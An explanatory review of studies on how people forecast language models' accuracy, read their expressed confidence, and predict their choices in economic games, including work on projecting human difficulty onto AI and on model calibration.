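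The degree of projection, $\lambda$, ranges from 0 to 1. At 1, people expect the AI to struggle exactly where humans do, and at 0 they judge its difficulties correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that people start from human difficulty and then adjust using any clues they have about the machine. The vaguer the clues, the larger $\lambda$ is. Dreyfuss and Raux don't say whether projection is a mistake, since human difficulty may be the best guide available to someone who knows little about a machine.

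### 414 math problems

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether problems that are harder for people are also harder for ChatGPT. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and paid adults to solve them. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the average person solved 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone solved. A problem's difficulty for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in whether ChatGPT got it right.

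The researchers then asked 911 people to forecast whether ChatGPT had answered problems correctly, and 222 others to forecast the same for a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and gave the percentage chance of a correct answer. Participants earned a bonus for accurate forecasts.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, very close to its real success rate. They were much worse at predicting which problems it would solve. Their forecasts fell by 0.32 percentage points for every point of difficulty for humans, from around 90% on the easiest problems to around 65% on the hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Forecasts about people fell by 0.65 percentage points for every point of difficulty and predicted the actual results much better.

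The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto it. Dreyfuss and Raux found some evidence for another explanation, that participants may have forecast ChatGPT's performance much as they would forecast that of a person who is very good at math. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for forecasts about people was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

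In the next part of the experiment, participants forecast how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and could then revise their forecast. As the Ability Model predicts, a success raised their forecasts more if the problem they saw was hard for humans, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, the rise after a success was 1.6 points larger and the drop after a failure was 0.8 points smaller. Participants forecasting a person's performance revised in the same directions, but by somewhat more. These revisions make sense for a person, but ChatGPT's failures on easy problems did not indicate that it would fail on hard ones.

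The 82% figure is now out of date. If a newer model solved nearly every school problem, the same forecasts would be slightly too low on easy problems and far too low on hard ones.

### Reasonable and unreasonable mistakes

A wrong answer can also look better or worse depending on whether a person might have given it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the user's and shows its answer, which the site's staff have checked. When Dewey is wrong, it has usually given a good answer to a different question. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or discuss the best brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

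The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which two users asked the same thing and got equally useless answers. Parents rated how likely a reasonable human was to misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. About half saw the more reasonable mistake from each pair, and the rest saw the less reasonable one.

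Both groups lowered their estimate of how often Dewey answers correctly, but the drop was 80% larger among participants who saw the less reasonable mistakes. At the end, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the group that saw the less reasonable mistakes (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the other group (about 15 people) used Dewey. With so few users, the size of this last difference is very uncertain.

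Since both groups judged the same chatbot, at least one must have been wrong about it on average. Most of Dewey's answers were useful, but Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the stranger mistakes misled people, because Dewey matches text using a different measure of similarity from a human reader's. A match that looks absurd to a parent can be a near miss by that measure.

### Sixty rounds of feedback

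According to Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, people may keep projecting human difficulty onto a model even after seeing many of its results. Someone who fully projects human difficulty and sees an AI beat humans at hard problems concludes that it has more ability than humans. In the Ability Model, more ability means doing at least as well on every task, so they give the AI the easy problems too. If they instead see the AI lose to humans on easy problems, they conclude that it has less ability and stop using it altogether. They never settle on using it for only one kind of problem, even when that would be best.

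The experiment used two sets of math problems. Humans solved 78% of the "blue" problems and 23% of the "green" ones, and the AI solved 66% of each. For each of 60 problems, participants chose whether to give it to a human or to the AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. Finally, they chose who would solve ten more problems of each color.

The best choice was to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI, which would solve 14.4 of the 20 on average. Giving everything to the AI would solve 13.2, and giving everything to humans 10.1. Using the AI too much therefore reduced the number of problems solved by a fairly small amount.

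For one group, the researchers presented the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and example answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other, they called it a "black box" and described its behavior in the passive voice, without human references. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

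These percentages come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box presentation also made people less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which color was harder for humans. They told the 117 people in the later sample that the blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level.

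The black-box presentation also lowered people's expectations of the AI, which by itself could make them delegate less. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for participants' initial expectations. Participants in the Morgan group who expected the AI to do well on easy problems tended to expect the same on hard ones. In the black-box group, forecasts for easy and hard problems had become unrelated by the end.

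Dreyfuss and Raux did not ask participants whether they thought Morgan had a mind. The typing effect and the name may have affected people's choices without changing what they believed about the machine.

### Expecting an AI to be good at everything

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found a similar tendency with trivia questions. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an "AI system". The researchers chose language models whose scores on each topic were close to those of the human partners, so participants had no good reason to rate the AI higher.

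Among participants who received no feedback, those with an AI partner thought it had scored 3.0 points higher than they had, out of 12, while those with a human partner put the difference at 0.8 points. Other participants, who saw both actual scores after every set, adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

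Participants who received feedback noticed that their partner was better at some topics than others. But they expected an AI's scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even though the real scores varied between topics about as much for AIs as for people. When the less accurate AI partners did badly, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including math and video games, where they had been underestimating the AI. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

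This doesn't look like simple anthropomorphism, because participants expected a person's strengths to vary more than an AI's. Among participants without feedback, those who thought they had done badly on a set of questions expected another person to have done worse on it too, but hardly lowered their estimate for an AI. They may have thought of computers as machines that store facts. On Dreyfuss and Raux's math problems, however, people did expect ChatGPT to do worse where humans did. People may think trivia depends more on looking things up and math more on ability, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

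### From one question to another

Users rarely see a model's scores on whole sets of questions. More often, they see it answer one question and wonder whether it will get the next one right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the rule people use to form a belief about one answer from another, which they call the human generalization function. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate.

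The questions came from 79 tasks in two large collections of test questions for language models, covering subjects from law to logic puzzles. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. People can probably infer nothing about a model's arithmetic from its correct answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used its predictions to choose most of the pairs for the next round. After seven such rounds and a final test round, they had 18,972 judgments. Because of this selection, the judgments include far more changed estimates than random pairs would produce.

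BERT also modeled the human generalization function. From the two questions and whether the first answer was right, it predicted the probability that a person would change their estimate. On 492 new pairs, its AUROC was 0.81. A rule that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. GPT-4, given ten examples but no special training, scored 0.64. People's generalizations therefore follow patterns that a program can learn from the wording of the questions.

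Some of the patterns resemble the Ability Model. BERT predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% of the time against 32%, on average). It also predicted that people would learn little about a model's ability in chemistry from a right answer to a basic question about colors, but more from a wrong one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people carry conclusions from math to physics, but not from math to literature, because they think ability in math is related to ability in physics.

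Kelly and colleagues' participants seem to have generalized more freely between topics, but the experiments differ in how much people saw. One answer to a random question is weak evidence about anything else, while a score on 12 questions could reasonably change someone's view of an AI as a whole.

### How a better model can do worse

A more capable model can be less useful if people generalize wrongly about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. The second answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model does at least as well as the first on every question, but people may wrongly trust it with single-variable calculus because students normally learn that before multivariable calculus.

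A user who tries the first model soon finds that it can only do arithmetic, and uses it for nothing else. They then see the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem and conclude that it can do all of math. If they ask the second model 100 questions of each of three kinds, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. They ask the first model only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right.

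Vafa and colleagues measure this with the share of correct answers among the questions that people choose to ask:

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

Here $h(x\mid f)$ is the proportion of the user's questions to model $f$ that are question $x$, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers $x$ correctly and 0 if not. The first model scores 100% and the second 67%. On an ordinary benchmark, both models get the same questions, so the second could never score lower than the first.

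Whether the user is worse off depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer is worth one dollar and a wrong one costs $c$ dollars, the first model earns the user 100 dollars and the second earns 200 − 100$c$. The second is still better if errors cost less than a dollar each. If nobody checks the answers and an error is expensive, the user does better with the weaker model.

The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models, including GPT-4 and several small open models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing a model answer one question, and compared these estimates with the model's answer to a second question. They scored each model for users with different attitudes to risk. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) for users who rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely to be right than wrong. For users who demand 99% confidence, GPT-4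 scored lowest (0.379), and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest (0.392).

The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and estimated beliefs, not from people using the models. The low scores are more informative than the ranking. The 99% score depends almost entirely on how much people would have doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. Scores near 0.38 mean that, for all eight models, people would have given the wrong answers about a 60% chance of being right, on average.

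The survey also includes cases where people's predictions were wrong. One puzzle described soccer players swapping positions and asked where one of them ended up. After seeing a correct answer, people became more confident that the model would solve a nearly identical puzzle, as they would be right to do with a person, but the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 solved the first and failed the second.

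### Whether models fail where people do

Projection misleads people less when a model's errors follow human difficulty more closely. The errors barely followed it in Dreyfuss and Raux's data, but Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found a clear relationship in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting data. For each kind of task, they worked out how difficult people expected a question to be. All three families answered correctly less often on questions that people expected to be harder. The main exception was BLOOM on addition.

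The two studies used very different ranges of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux's problems came from school math, while Zhou and colleagues' addition problems had up to 100 digits and their science questions went up to graduate level. A forecaster who expects more mistakes in 100-digit sums than in two-digit ones will usually be right, but may do no better than chance at predicting which of two eighth-grade problems a model will miss.

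People who rely on the Ability Model also tend to expect a safe zone, a level of difficulty below which a capable solver almost never fails. Zhou and colleagues found very few such zones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even on the simplest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with little progress on easy ones. In one of their examples, a user who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers may see it fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but answer correctly when the sum is typed as "3913 + 92 =". Post-training made models correct more often, but their failures were less concentrated among the harder questions.

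A careful person is also more likely to say "I don't know" as questions get harder. These models were hardly more likely to refuse or give another non-answer. In the newer models, wrong answers had largely replaced non-answers, so a user could not take an answer as a sign that the model was able to answer the question correctly.

Zhou and colleagues tested only models from 2023 or earlier, so the error rates they found are also out of date. In a later document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from 2024 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that such failures still happened, but not how often.

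Results for more recent models are mixed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from a few given letters. It compared the words the models missed with those missed by 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.42 for Claude Haiku and 0.41 for GPT-5-mini. For four of Alibaba's Qwen models it was between 0.28 and 0.30, and the larger ones matched people no better than the smaller ones. Someone who predicted these models' misses from human difficulty would beat chance but still make many mistakes.

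The relationship was even weaker on *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and vocabulary. The median model correctly answered 58% of the questions labeled easy, 50% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. The labels reflect annotators' judgments of difficulty, which may not match what people actually get wrong.

How hard an answer is for people to grade can also be a misleading guide to how hard it is for a model. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results from many studies in which language models graded students' short written answers, and found that agreement among human graders on a question did not reliably predict how well a model's grades would match theirs. Human graders often disagree because a question or its scoring guide is vague, while models are more likely to make mistakes because of children's spelling or the way their software splits words into tokens.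 The researchers warn against "anthropomorphizing item difficulty".

These results show that how hard people find a task can be a fair guide to model performance on one kind of task and almost useless on another. They don't show a trend over time, because each study used different tasks and a different measure of difficulty. Asking a model to rank the questions by difficulty may not help. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models' estimates of which questions students find hard were inaccurate, and were closer to each other than to the students' results.

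### Learning an uneven pattern

AI systems fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard, a pattern researchers often call the "jagged frontier." If people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI, they should be especially put off by failures on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

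Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with branches. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Under the rules, their best bid was what the chance was worth to them, so someone who expected to succeed half the time and didn't mind the risk should bid 25 cents.

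Average bids fell from 27 cents after people saw one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. People bid 23 cents on average after seeing errors on easy diagrams and 25 after seeing them on hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance and was smaller than the researchers had expected.

This is evidence against a strong form of projection, but it doesn't rule it out. In a questionnaire, people who had seen the tool fail at easy diagrams became less optimistic about what AI could do for them. The average bid also may not reflect what people expected of particular diagrams. Someone who saw errors only on easy diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. Participants also had to write the instructions themselves, so their bids partly reflect confidence in their own writing.

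Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid much less than those who saw five errors on hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. They may have already learned that AI can fail at simple things, but Anthis and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they found the pattern in an exploratory analysis.

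The errors were also unusually easy to understand. Participants saw the diagrams in increasing or decreasing order of difficulty, with all the failures at one end, and then read a summary. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. They propose repeating the experiment with errors that depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels, and expect people would then rely on the tool less. Everyday chatbot use is probably closer to that version, because users see tasks in no particular order and often don't find out which answers were wrong.

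## Judging from the wording whether an answer is right

A user can also judge whether a model's answer is right by how it reads, as people often do with each other. A doctor who explains a diagnosis fluently and in detail seems to know more than one who hesitates, and a doctor who says "I'm not sure" gives the patient a reason to get a second opinion.

Cues in the wording work fairly well for judging people's answers, because someone who knows no physics usually can't write a page of plausible physics, and someone who hedges usually feels unsure. But they can still mislead. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative, although the extra length added no information.

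A language model can write a page of plausible physics whether or not its answer is right, because pretraining makes it fluent on almost any subject. People who rate answers tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so Steyvers and colleagues suggest that post-training on their ratings makes models sound more convincing than they should. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most likely next words are ones that support it. They did not test either hypothesis.

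*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to another cause. Many tests give a model a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If tests deducted $c$ points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for a penalty of one point.

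### Readers' confidence and the model's

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well readers can tell whether a model's answer is right. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, and gave GPT-4o mini short trivia questions. Each model answered and then explained its answer. The researchers showed these explanations to 122 people in the US, few of whom had expert knowledge of the subjects. Each person read 40 explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

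The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which the readers never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose, relative to the other three. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
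|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Expected calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Expected calibration error, readers | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| AUROC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |

Readers were less well calibrated than all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly, compared with 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who had learned from experience how often the model is right would therefore have been overconfident in the experiment.

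The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the readers did on the same questions, so the choice of questions does not easily explain the readers' low AUROC. With GPT-4o mini, the readers' calibration error was nearly as low as the model's, but they were only slightly better than chance at telling which answers were right.

When people can't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, they have to discard many right answers to avoid errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence is well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71. In this simulation, reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers means discarding 52% of the correct answers. Someone relying on judgments like those of Steyvers and colleagues' readers would probably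 have to discard even more.

### Length and expressed doubt

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, regardless of their internal confidence. The explanations were either long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), or a single sentence without reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

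One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to be unsure, it wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which makes no sense for carts stuck together. GPT-3.5 could produce reasons to doubt a correct answer as fluently as reasons to believe it.

Readers were most confident when the model wrote that it was sure and least confident when it wrote that it was unsure. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences, and the statistical evidence moderately favored no difference.

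The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed the data from the second experiment, keeping only the judgments where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" at a confidence of up to 65% and "sure" above 75%. Compared with ordinary explanations, calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM 2 and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o mini. AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69.

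These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same data they used to measure the gains. For GPT-3.5, AUROC averaged 0.65 and calibration error 0.20 across all the cutoffs they tried, still better than with ordinary explanations. They got similar results when they had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrite their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain.

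So readers can reasonably treat "I'm not sure" as a warning if developers make a model's wording depend on its confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, however, such wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate when they gave them after reading the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases and the model was right in 39%.

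Longer explanations may not always be more convincing. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to reasoning problems. In seven of the answers, the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. The professionals had an estimated 25% chance of catching the error in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. Because only seven answers were wrong, these differences may be due more to the particular problems than to length.

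### How well current models' confidence tracks correctness

Matching the wording to a model's confidence helps people judge an answer only if that confidence is a good guide to whether the answer is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to state how likely their answers were to be correct. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems and, with one exception, underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people.

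To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within a certain number of years, which the researchers checked against official life tables. On average, the models stated a 34% chance of being within one year, when the true figure was 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the true figure was 92%. The correlation between stated and true probabilities was 0.94 for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and 0.48 for the others.

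Later results also vary between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that results also depend on when the model is asked for its confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence about math problems had an AUROC of 0.50 before it solved them, no better than guessing, and 0.79 afterwards. The 0.79 is close to the figures for the older models Steyvers and colleagues tested, although the questions and confidence measures were different.

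A model's high stated confidence may partly reflect that it has settled on an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in models without special training in reasoning, confidence expressed in words or numbers was a better predictor of whether the model would decline to answer than of whether it was right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models judged an answer more accurately when it appeared in the user's message than as their own. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' suggestion that a model tends to support what it has already written.

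### Whether readers have improved

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of readers in *When Should I Trust This?*. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 US adults who regularly used generative AI one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Participants rated the correct answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63, on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

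If the ratings followed a bell curve, that difference would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.55. This is lower than in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, but each person here rated only one answer instead of 40, so differences in how people use the scale make right and wrong answers harder to separate. The test gives no sign that readers had become better at spotting errors, but because the researchers prepared the answers themselves, it does not show whether newer models' own mistakes are easier or harder to spot.

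Some participants also saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence, such as a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label. The researchers assigned these signs at random, yet they changed the ratings as much as correctness did, with ratings of 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. When participants then learned whether the answer was right, their trust rose or fell sharply, and a wrong answer lowered trust more if it had come with a sign of high confidence. Participants cared about accuracy but had not been able to judge it from the screenshot.

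A number does not necessarily make a model's confidence clearer. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users about confidence labels like "85%". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

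In the survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Knowing this can keep people from being overconfident on average, but it isn't enough to identify which answers are wrong.

### Human-likeness or no way to check

One explanation for these results is that people trust a chatbot too much because it seems human. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites several earlier studies in which people trusted robots, avatars and conversational agents more when these had more human-like features. A simpler explanation is that readers who don't know the right answer can't check the chatbot's, and would do no better with a text that seemed less human.

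In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people rely more on a language model when they attribute more of a mind to such models. They divided 604 people into four groups. Three groups watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. Participants then answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. Those who watched the companion video attributed more mental capacities to language models, but they relied on Theta no more than the others did. In all four groups, participants gave the same answer as Theta about three quarters of the time.

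Participants agreed with Theta on 71% of the questions it answered correctly and 80% of those it answered incorrectly, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that some participants had mistaken beliefs. For example, many people would probably say that everyone is born with fingerprints, but a rare genetic condition leaves some people without them. A reader who checks Theta's answer against that belief would reject the correct answer.

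Participants noticed when Theta contradicted itself, for instance by writing that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the government has banned diving there. They agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its inconsistent ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the inconsistent answers, so thinking of the model as a machine may have made them more alert. Noticing contradictions did not help participants answer correctly, because the researchers had put them in right and wrong answers equally often.

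People can also trust a chatbot more without seeing it as more human. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied how warm, competent and empathetic a chatbot seemed to 115 people. Greater competence predicted more trust but did not make the chatbot seem more human, while greater warmth predicted both. Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues found that people took more of ChatGPT's advice if they thought it was more intelligent, but not if they thought it was more conscious.

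People who can check an answer judge it more accurately. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts had also rated the videos themselves, so they could compare the AI's ratings with their own. Their AUROC for telling the errors from correct ratings was 0.77, and they caught large errors more often than small ones.

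But being able to check an answer is not always enough. The wrong physics answer in Warren and colleagues' study multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, which anyone who remembered Newton's second law could have noticed. Yet the researchers found no evidence that participants who saw a sign of the chatbot's confidence told right answers from wrong ones any better in physics than on the other topics. Some had probably forgotten the law, and others may not have tried to check. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people who thought they could answer more than half of the questions on a subject themselves were no better at judging the model's answers than people who expected to do worse. But these people may have misjudged how much they knew.

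The evidence therefore favors the simpler explanation, provided that explanation also covers people who could check an answer but don't. Anthropomorphism may still play a part, since a reader can take "I am sure" as they would from a person without believing that the model has a mind. Researchers could test this by showing people the same explanations, some under a person's name and some under a model's. If length and expressed certainty had the same effect under both names, readers would be applying the same rules to models as to people. None of these experiments made that comparison.

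## Predicting what a model will choose

Many questions people ask a language model have no correct answer. How much of their savings someone should put in a risky fund, for example, depends on how much risk they can tolerate. To predict what a model will choose in such a case, a user has to guess what it tends to favor, and its record on math problems won't help much. When predicting another person's choice, people often start from what they would do themselves.

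He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people do the same with a chatbot, and looked for two errors. Anthropomorphic projection means expecting a model's choices to be closer to the average human choice than they are. Self-projection means expecting a model to choose as one would, as when a generous person expects the model to be generous. Both errors are about a model's preferences, unlike the projection of human difficulty, which is about its ability.

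### Nine choices and ten forecasts

In January 2025, the researchers recruited 300 US adults online and gave them nine problems, with real money at stake. In two bets, participants could stake any part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of getting back three times the stake, and any part of 200 tokens on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake. To measure patience, the researchers asked how many tokens participants would need in 60 days to give up 150 tokens in 30 days. In four dictator games, participants divided tokens with a stranger who had no say. Each token they gave away became two tokens for the stranger in one of these games and half a token in another.

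The last two problems were games of strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate (80 tokens each) than if both defect (70 each), but each player gains 10 tokens by defecting, whatever the other does. In the guessing game, which economists call a beauty contest, everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins.

Participants then learned that an AI chatbot had faced the same problems on behalf of a busy user. They read its exact instructions and predicted its average choice in all nine problems and in a new dictator game with 200 tokens. Each prediction within 10% of the true average earned them 10 cents. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

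| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
| Bet from 200 tokens | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.16 |
| Tokens needed for waiting | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.15 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.4 | 90.4 | 142.6 | 0.16 |
| Gift from 100, doubled for the stranger | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.11 |
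| Gift from 100, halved for the stranger | 27.9 | 29.7 | 38.6 | 0.17 |
| Rate of cooperation | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Number in the guessing game | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 |

The researchers had fixed the score in the last column before collecting any data, in a plan they registered as *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025). If $P$ is the average prediction, $Y$ the model's average choice and $X$ the average human choice, relative prediction accuracy is

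$$1-\frac{|P-Y|}{|P-Y|+|P-X|}$$

The score is 1 if the average prediction matches the model's average choice, 0 if it matches people's, and 0.5 if it lies halfway between them. In the dictator game with 100 tokens, people gave 27.27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.68, but it gave an average of 48.94. The prediction was 17.26 tokens from the model's choice and 4.41 from people's, so the score is 1 − 17.26/21.67, or about 0.20. This was the highest of the nine scores, and the lowest was 0.08, so in every problem the average prediction was much closer to what people did than to what GPT-4o did.

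The score can make a prediction look more accurate than it was, because it ignores whether the chatbot's choice was higher or lower than people's. Participants predicted that the chatbot would bet slightly more of the 100 tokens than people did. It bet far less, but the prediction still scores 0.15. In the other eight problems, participants got the direction right but greatly underestimated the difference.

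Some of the low scores can also be explained without projection. In the prisoner's dilemma and the guessing game, the human average is near the middle of the scale, so a participant who had no idea and answered 50 would appear to be projecting. The dictator games are better evidence of projection, because answering 50 out of 100 there would have been almost exactly right.

Participants also failed to predict that GPT-4o would give more in the dictator games when each token was worth more to the stranger. It gave 64 tokens when each was worth two, 49 when each was worth one, and 39 when each was worth half. People gave about 28 and predicted that the chatbot would give about 30, whatever the tokens were worth.

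### One set of forecasts, four models

Since participants didn't know which chatbot they were predicting, He and colleagues also compared the predictions with the choices of three other models from the same period. With 100 tokens to divide, GPT-4o-mini gave 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. The average prediction of 31.68 was therefore within one token of GPT-4o-mini's choice but far off for both Gemini models. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 93% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro never.

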